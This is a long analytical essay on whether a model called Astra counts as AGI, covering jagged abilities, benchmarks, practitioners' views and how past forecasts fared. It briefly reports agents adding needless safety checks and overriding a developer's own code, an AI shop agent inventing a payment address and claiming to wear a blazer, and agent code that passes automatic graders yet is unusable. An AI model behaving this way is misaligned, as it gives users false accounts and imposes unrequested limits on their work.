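OpenAI's figures can fairly be read in three ways. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 equally long tasks and redoes the ones it fails, and checking takes no time. At the best success rate, 79%, the researcher has 21 tasks left and the job is mostly automated. At 46%, the closest figure to an average, 54 are left and the researcher finishes almost twice as fast. At 25%, 75 are left and the agent is a modest help.

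The worst case matters even more when one step depends on another. Suppose a project needs an agent to monitor a training run and then write serving code. If it succeeds without help 79% of the time on the first task and 25% on the second, and the two chances are independent, it will do both only about 20% of the time.

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes jagged models as reaching expert level on many challenging tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. In an older example from Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an AI running a small shop at Anthropic invented an address for payments, sold metal cubes at a loss, and told a customer that it would be waiting by the store in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

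Astra's abilities are also uneven. AGI Society lists its score as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line.

People who disagree about Astra often weigh its strengths and weaknesses differently. Walsh's test depends on its worst skill, since one trivial failure would be enough for it to fail. LEAP's definition is nearly as strict, because it requires high performance in every desk job. Huang's test, building a billion-dollar company, depends more on a system's best skills, since a system could pass and still be very bad at many other things.

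The right approach depends on what someone wants to know. A company that hopes to replace an employee with AI has to consider the system's weakest skill among those the job requires. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. That weakness doesn't matter to a mathematician who needs a proof.

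The low figures may rise, since success rates for both task lengths at least doubled between March and October. The change is hard to interpret exactly, because researchers may have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, or learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

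### Does AGI need new ideas?

People who agree about Astra's current weaknesses can still disagree about whether more computing power and training will remove them. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. The panel, which began work in mid-2024, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% said this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

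It is easy to read too much into that result, because the question did not ask when AGI would arrive. Someone who expected a breakthrough in 2027 could have answered "very unlikely". The respondents also answered at least about a year and a half before Astra's release, and "current approaches" have changed since then. Companies now put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures.

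In April 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that people had debated how far text models could go, but the answer was now definite: "it is going to go to AGI".

Astra can't settle this, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI built it. Brockman declined to discuss its architecture with Stratechery. According to Axios, OpenAI has disclosed that Astra's training run was its largest, used more than 100,000 chips, and was the first that other models played a significant role in supervising. Even if everyone agreed that Astra was AGI, a respondent from the AAAI survey could say that the new ingredients had made the difference.

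#### Memory and continual learning

A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed once its training ends. Anything it learns after that has to be stored in notes or other information it can consult. Some critics think AGI needs continual learning, in which experience changes the model itself. When Stratechery's interviewer raised this, Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He cares more about whether the system adapts to its user, and he said that writing things down in a scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far".

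The ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support his view. Better memory raised Astra's score from 62.7% to nearly 100% with no change to the model. But Astra only had to remember one game at a time, whereas an employee builds up knowledge of customers, colleagues and past mistakes over years. The games don't test whether stored notes would work as well over that period.

#### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can train a system to be skilled if they have enough data. He instead measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize therefore counts the actions a player needs, and before launching ARC-AGI-3 it expected AI to keep needing more actions than people.

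That prediction was wrong. With the fuller memory, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human median was hard to beat because it included only players who had finished the level.

By other measures Astra is very inefficient. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800, enough to pay people for roughly a thousand completed games, far more than the benchmark contains. Joscha Bach, another founder of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. A system that learns a new game quickly after training on an enormous amount of data therefore meets Chollet's standard in one sense, but not Bach's.

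#### World models and physical skill

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. His reason is that most of what a child knows about the physical world comes from seeing and acting, and little of it appears in text. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems built around a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action so that the system can plan.

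Agüera y Arcas disagrees with LeCun's view of text. He told Musser that predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains a much broader ability. People can lose language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess, but he thinks language and reasoning are not separate in these models.

Astra shows that a model of this kind can at least build simple world models. In ARC-AGI-3 it worked out how unfamiliar games behaved and recorded objects, positions and planned moves in a compact notation it invented. Marcus, who has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that manipulates explicit symbols, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, though he adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. OpenAI could equally take it as evidence that a model will develop symbols without anyone designing them in.

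A small game with fixed rules is also much easier to model than a kitchen. AGI Society reviews older proposals such as Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. Its headline scores for Astra all come from work on a computer, so they provide little evidence about LeCun's point on physical skill. AGI as LEAP defines it could still arrive even if LeCun is right that language models will never run a household, unless desk work also requires a physical understanding of the world.

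### From test scores to useful work

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. There is good evidence that scores can overstate a model's ability. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood, because it lacked proper tests or was badly formatted or written. An automatic grader that only checks whether code runs correctly would have passed it.

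Benchmarks can also make a model look worse than it is, because a broken task can reject a correct answer. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding test, were broken.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even accurate scores would be a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric power.

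Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

One reply is that software spreads faster than electric motors because nobody has to rebuild a factory to use it. Brockman told Stratechery that, until recently, engineers had to write a special connector for each piece of software before an AI could use it. A model that can use software through the screen doesn't need one, which removes one of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on.

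*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. The paper's authors all work for OpenAI, some as contractors.

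Codex use is nearly universal at OpenAI, but Johnston and colleagues found that adoption was lower and more uneven elsewhere. Their study measures how much people use the tool, not how much more they get done. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every figure in it and still expect productivity to rise slowly, because factory owners also bought electric motors long before they learned to use them well.

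Another reply is that if AI can speed up AI research, its abilities could grow very fast while hospitals, law firms and the rest of the economy barely change. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter published a response, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which reports that the best agents still did poorly at research without a fixed goal. It calls this an unresolved bottleneck but concedes that self-improving AI might not depend on that kind of research.

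Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of economic growth that investors expect from AI. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, but he told Roytburg that Astra had added little. He also cited the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. Investors apparently do not expect explosive growth soon. That is evidence against a rapid economic transformation, but it doesn't establish whether Astra is AGI, because yields would also stay low if AGI had arrived and companies took decades to make good use of it.

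## Does working closely with AI make people judge it more limited?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) answers readers who dispute his forecast of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 2030. One reader asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using AI every day. The reader claimed to have one, and wrote that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel replied that he uses the models daily and has argued for a year and a half that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

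Working closely with AI can mean using a released coding agent, as an engineer does, or training its successor, as a researcher does. The reader assumed that someone who works with AI all day judges it better than a commentator does. Others think that daily work makes people too pessimistic because it focuses them on today's problems. Both views tend to treat these kinds of work as the same.

### Daily failures and difficult tools

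People who use AI all day see more of its failures than people who watch demonstrations, and each failure takes more of their time than a success. Suppose an engineer gives an agent 20 tasks a day and it gets 18 right. If she spends a minute accepting each good result and an hour repairing each bad one, she spends 18 minutes on the successes and two hours on the failures, or 87% of her time with the agent on its mistakes. With a better model that fails only once a day, she still spends three quarters of that time on mistakes. So it won't feel to her as if the agent is saving her a lot of work, even if it is.

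Still, her evidence is better than a demonstration, which shows only what someone chose to show. But seeing AI fail can't be enough to make people sceptical. Staff at frontier companies probably see more failures than anyone, in unfinished models that nobody else sees, and many of them expect rapid progress.

Difficult tools may also distort people's judgement in another way. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) looked at articles in which heads of AI research labs and others argued that AGI was decades away. He found they tended to give three reasons: they did not know how to build AGI with current technology, they found even current results very hard to achieve, and they saw every day how stupid AI systems still were.

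Yudkowsky thinks the second of these is almost irrelevant to the date. Companies pay leading researchers to do things that are not yet easy. Once a student can easily use a technique, the researchers move on to something harder, so their work feels difficult however fast the field is moving. He asked people on Twitter how many years back they would have to go before a single graduate today could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five years.

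He also gives examples from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

These examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Yudkowsky picked cases in which the breakthrough came. He admits that people also said flight was "decades away" when it really was. If the work feels equally hard fifty years and two years before a breakthrough, that feeling is not evidence about whether AGI is near or far off.

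One of the essay's readers made a subtler point with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling it until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs arrive like this, a forecast of "twenty years" can be reasonable a month before the event. But the chance of a 1 within the next two rolls is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, so a practitioner who reasons this way can't rule out a short wait even though the average wait is long.

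### Narrow expertise, old hype and reputation

Most practitioners know one part of AI well. Yudkowsky argues that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project's researchers know, while a typical researcher has only average knowledge of the field. When Fermi's team was running the first reactor at the University of Chicago, physicists outside the project probably still felt that nuclear energy was fifty years away.

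The best reply is that a general system needs many abilities, and the people working on a missing one may know most about the delay. A reader who worked on AI applications also objected that seeing no sign of a secret breakthrough is at least weak evidence that there isn't one. Narrow expertise also doesn't always make people more pessimistic about progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' estimates of progress in their own areas pointed to a slightly earlier date than their forecasts for HLMI.

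Practitioners also remember earlier waves of excitement. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions and seeing how they turned out (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel). One disappointment was his own work in OpenAI's early years on an agent that would use a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never does anything right, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

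However, an old failure is a reason to expect a new one only if its cause remains. Karpathy thinks his project came too early because it had no language model to build on. Developers now start with one, and their agents are much more competent.

People may also be sceptical to protect their reputations. Yudkowsky cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. He thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and that no similar signal will make it socially safe to respond to AGI.

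Yudkowsky saw a similar reluctance at a conference where most of the famous AI researchers on a panel agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that the panel had been giving the audience the socially desirable answer.

Silence is weak evidence for that. It can be harder to name one task that AI won't do in two years than to judge that AI is a long way from matching the full range of human abilities. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient will recover slowly without knowing what the patient will be able to do next week.

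Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found more direct evidence of social pressure when they interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. A professor told them that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A PhD student said that people who raise the idea of runaway AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But the interviews were anonymous, and the academics were still more sceptical than company staff, so fear of public embarrassment is unlikely to fully explain their scepticism, though they may have absorbed the norms of their profession.

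### Or do practitioners know more?

Even if all these biases exist, the sceptics may be right, because people who work with AI see problems that others miss. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, the software engineer Charity Majors (2026) recalls attending a talk about using AI to finish rewrites in a few weeks that would once have taken a year or more. Managers in the audience were eager to show the recording to their reluctant engineers. But Majors knew other people at the presenter's company, who called the projects a horror show. They granted that he had made some progress, but some teams were still cleaning up after him months later.

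This is a second-hand story about one company, but it matches METR's finding that early-2025 agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't be used without changes. The managers couldn't have learned about this problem from the talk.

Expertise can also make someone sceptical of a particular claim without making them dismissive of AI. Arvind Narayanan leads a team at Princeton that studies how to evaluate AI agents. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), an account of his July keynote at ICML, he takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, but argues that no milestone inside a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

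One way to distinguish bias from knowledge is to watch how sceptics respond when the technology improves. Informed sceptics should name particular faults and become less sceptical as those faults disappear, while biased sceptics will tend to replace each fault with another and keep the same overall opinion. Karpathy's case is useful because he explained his doubts in detail shortly before the tools changed.

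### Andrej Karpathy's change of mind

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy objected to talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a "decade of agents". He thought an agent should be like an employee or an intern, and that existing agents were not intelligent enough, could not use computers properly and did not remember what people told them. When Patel asked why this would take a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said the problems looked solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

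Karpathy had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show how to build a complete, simple version of ChatGPT. Coding agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for combining results from eight chips that train a model together, but the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added needless safety checks and used outdated functions. They did better with routine code and with Rust, a programming language he knew less well.

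Karpathy said his timelines were longer than other people's partly because building better AI means writing code that nobody has written before, and the models were bad at that. He accused the industry of pretending that its agents were amazing when their work was "slop", and suggested that companies might be trying to raise money.

Karpathy changed his mind within about two months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* quotes him as saying that agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. The change was smaller than the article's headline suggests. It says he called agents "useless" in October, but he told Patel that month that he used them daily and found them extremely impressive, though not for nanochat.

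Other people changed their minds at about the same time. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls recording a video about why many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but opinion shifted back toward shorter timelines before he could publish it. He reviewed the evidence that progress had sped up and found it less decisive than it first looked. He also noted that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

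Karpathy's October complaints seem to reflect knowledge more than bias, since they were specific and he dropped many of them when the tools improved. But he based his estimate of a decade partly on how hard the problems felt, as Yudkowsky would have expected, and some of that difficulty disappeared in weeks. He seems to have judged the agents of October fairly but not foreseen how much they would improve by December. His ten-year forecast could still be right, because better coding does not give a model lasting memory, which was also on his list.

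In May 2026 Karpathy joined the Anthropic team responsible for Claude's large training runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He had changed his mind roughly five months earlier, so the job did not cause the change. His new opinion may have made the job more attractive.

By October 2026 he was arguing that most people have no idea what AI can do. *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports a post in which he estimated that six billion people have hardly used a language model and one to two billion occasionally use free versions. He estimated that about 20 million use the best commercial models for technical work, and only about 5,000 have access to the strongest internal systems, in which thousands of agents can work together for weeks. He added that he had been typing his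 own code less than a year earlier.

*刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists Karpathy's three explanations for the gap: most people don't give models hard enough problems, models are best at work with checkable results, and people have access to very different systems. The last is hard for an outsider to assess. Karpathy now works for a company that benefits if people believe its unreleased models are extraordinary, but its staff would also be the first to know if they were.

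### Who is most certain about a technology?

Long before ChatGPT, sociologists were studying how people's closeness to research affects their confidence in it. Harry Collins, who spent decades following physicists as they tried to detect gravitational waves, described how a finding looks more certain to people further from the laboratory, a pattern he called "distance lends enchantment". People who run an experiment know about the doubtful readings, the adjustments to the equipment and the arguments over which results to count. Their published paper leaves out most of this, and a newspaper report leaves out more.

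In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern, which he called the certainty trough. Uncertainty is high among the people closest to the technology, the engineers who design and test the guidance systems, because they know what the tests leave out. It is lowest among committed users, such as officers who rely on the missiles but did not produce the evidence that they work. It rises again among people further away, who distrust the whole programme or support a rival weapon.

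In AI, the engineers who build and test a model would be on the left, and critics of the industry would be on the right. The managers at Majors's conference would be in the dip, because they had committed to AI coding but had not seen the clean-up. Collins's idea predicts that the critics should be more enchanted than the engineers because they are further away, while MacKenzie's trough allows for the critics' distrust.

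Collins and MacKenzie studied how sure people were of claims about experiments and machines that already existed, not forecasts. And even if AI's makers are less certain about it than its users, they don't necessarily think it more limited. A researcher who is very unsure where AI is heading might see a substantial chance of AGI within two years and also a substantial chance that it arrives after 2070.

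### Does distance lend enchantment to AI?

A team at University College London believes its survey supports Collins's idea. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv dated January 2020 to February 2024. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, but was not published until March 2026. It mostly asked about AI's benefits and harms and who should be responsible for them. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

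O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. To show this, their survey would have needed to compare people at different distances from AI and measure how certain each group was, and it did not really do either.

Most of the respondents were at a similar distance from AI research. All had written papers in AI or a related field, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The committed users at the bottom of MacKenzie's trough rarely write such papers, so the sample would have missed most of them.

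O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much each person's job involved AI. About 75% answered "mostly" and 20% "somewhat", so these two groups, of about 3,200 and 850 people, could be roughly compared. But the researchers compared respondents by gender, sector, optimism, belief that AGI is inevitable, and attitude to the public's understanding of AI, and not by how much their jobs involved AI.

The survey also did not ask people how certain they were. It found a wide range of opinions. For example, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. But a group can be this divided even if most of its members are sure of their answers. The survey has no answers to the same question from people who work less closely with AI.

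The comparison between sectors comes closest to testing Collins's idea, and its results are mixed. Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%), which fits the idea if they work more closely with the technology. But they were also more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. "Firms" is also a broad category, which can include both a company that trains frontier models and one that uses AI to sort invoices.

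The survey's clearest comparison goes against Collins, because the public, the group more distant from AI, was much less positive about its benefits than researchers were. O’Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. They found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, but only 57% of the public did. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

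That result would fit the right-hand side of the trough if the public counts as distrustful outsiders. The fit is loose because someone can be certain that AI works and still expect it to do harm. The team also cautions against reading its comparisons with the public too precisely, since the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample from one. The claim about distance may still be true, but this survey can't show it.

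### The divide between companies and universities

The 25 interviews are a better test of whether distance from frontier development affects people's judgments of AI, though the sample is very small. Field and colleagues spoke to seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, and five people from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked whether there was a clear path to AI that could automate AI research.

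Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a path forward through steady improvement of existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new concepts. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that transform a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and expected AI to do it by searching through an enormous number of possible design choices.

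The two groups often agreed about what would be difficult. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder, though they disagreed about how much harder.

Access to unreleased models could explain part of the divide. Company staff can see what the next model does before academics know about it. This gap in access may also grow, since half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, most often to avoid helping competitors. If access were the whole explanation, academics should have come to agree with company staff once the models of 2025 were public. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they did.

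Company staff have also lived through rapid progress. A former frontier-company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember the objections of two and four years earlier, and that "they just turned out to be false". Academics instead remember broken promises, and both memories are selective. The four former employees had presumably seen much of the same progress, yet their views were mixed. This is weak evidence, from only four people, that seeing progress first-hand doesn't always produce lasting confidence.

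The divide could exist even if nobody changed their mind. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. Suppose 50 of 100 academics think there is a clear path to automated research. If 20 of those believers and five of the 50 doubters join frontier companies, 80% of the companies' recruits will be believers, compared with 40% of the academics who stay at universities.

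Some of the more sceptical interviewees blamed commercial incentives, since frontier companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Anonymity gave staff less reason to exaggerate in interviews, but someone whose career depends on fast progress may come to believe in it sincerely. Company leaders also encourage staff to discuss AI that improves itself, while one company researcher thought academics avoid the subject partly for fear of losing funding. Each group therefore hears its own view repeated, and interviewees said colleagues in similar institutions tended to think alike.

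Local culture may matter as well. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and making money, and that people in China did not believe in an explosion of self-improving AI. Chinese companies train some of the world's most capable models, so if the professor is right about their staff, working on such models is not enough to produce the view common in Silicon Valley.

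These interviews do not fit the certainty trough well. As the makers, researchers who build frontier models should be the least certain, but they were more confident than the academics about where their work was leading. The theory would fit if we called these researchers committed insiders and the academics alienated outsiders, but it can fit almost any result if we reassign groups after seeing their answers. The trough may still exist inside a company, where the person who trained a model could have more doubts about it than the person who sells it. Neither the interviews nor the London survey tested this.

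### Two kinds of closeness

The most plausible reading is that working with released tools can make people judge AI more limited, because they have to deal with the tools' faults, while working on frontier development can have the opposite effect. Developers see those faults disappear as they build the next tool, and their colleagues expect the remaining ones to be fixed too. Someone can also experience both, as Karpathy has since joining Anthropic.

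The evidence for this is suggestive at best. For released tools, it consists mainly of individual accounts like those of Karpathy and Majors. For frontier development, it comes from interviews with 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author identified the themes in the interviews, and an AI model sorted people's positions into categories. The interviews also predate the improvement in agents that changed Karpathy's mind, so the divide may have narrowed or widened since.

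It is even less certain that working closely with AI causes either opinion, because these studies surveyed each person only once. A frontier company could learn more by asking new recruits for their forecasts on the day they arrive and again after six months of working with its internal models.

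## How accurate have experts been about short-term progress?

Confident and sceptical experts can also be compared by checking the forecasts they made years ago. Between June and October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 specialists and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers scored the forecasts for those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

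### AI in the 2022 tournament

Four of those questions asked how well AI would do on difficult tests. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result on each test.

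| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress on all four tests. The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raise every score. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. If the four scores always rose together, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore better evidence of one large surprise about language models than of four separate mistakes.

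The experts were less wrong about AI but no more accurate overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The experts' advantage on AI was offset by larger errors on other topics, such as climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

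In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Perhaps the AI experts knew something that the superforecasters didn't. Or perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly. Four related questions aren't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

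Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the four AI tests, so this result does not mean that AI forecasters should assume no change.

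Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so some kind of expertise did help. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

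### Forecasts one year ahead

People did better when they forecast AI scores a year ahead. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered AI Digest's survey, predicting where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, then scored their predictions.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
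| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

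The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. People who answered after that only had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%. The SWE-bench Verified score also jumped during the survey, from 55% to 71.7%.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests, based on the few dozen written explanations, that some people noted how hard the tasks were but didn't look at how fast scores had been rising. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that can break into computers attracts scrutiny.

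These respondents' advantage over the XPT's participants is more likely due to a shorter forecast and fresher data than to their greater optimism about AI. They had to predict only one year ahead, while the XPT's participants had to predict almost three, starting before most of them had used a capable chatbot. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. If optimism were the main reason they did better, the most optimistic respondents should have been the most accurate. Instead, those who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

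Even this unusually optimistic group underestimated revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30.4 billion. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

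The forecasters also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They gave a 30% chance that its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high", and it did. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered a model that gives meaningful help to someone with basic training, and they underestimated that possibility.

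METR nearly recorded the result that experts had more recently forecast for the end of 2026 within weeks of the survey opening. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened LEAP's eighth wave on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the longest horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

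That was still below the experts' forecast, so they had not yet been proved wrong. But they had expected the horizon to grow by 1.9 hours in eight months, and it had already grown by 1.6 hours in under three weeks. One model can be an outlier, and METR's estimates for long tasks are imprecise.

Their longer forecast shows more clearly that they expected a slowdown. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, or 17 months at one doubling every seven months, the pace METR found for the 50% horizon from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is closer to the trend, although in 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did.

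### The Millennium Prize forecast

LEAP's experts disagreed much more about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts questioned between August 18 and September 15, 2025, estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. The median estimate was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The middle half of the estimates for 2040 ran from 30% to 81%.

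People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems, within "a year or year and a half". Those with low forecasts tended to say that the Millennium problems need new concepts, unlike olympiad problems, which can be solved with known methods in an afternoon. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the Millennium problems.

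OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year after the wave closed. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians had found it. Hassabis was wrong about which company would do it, but his date was only about two months too early.

#### Has the question resolved?

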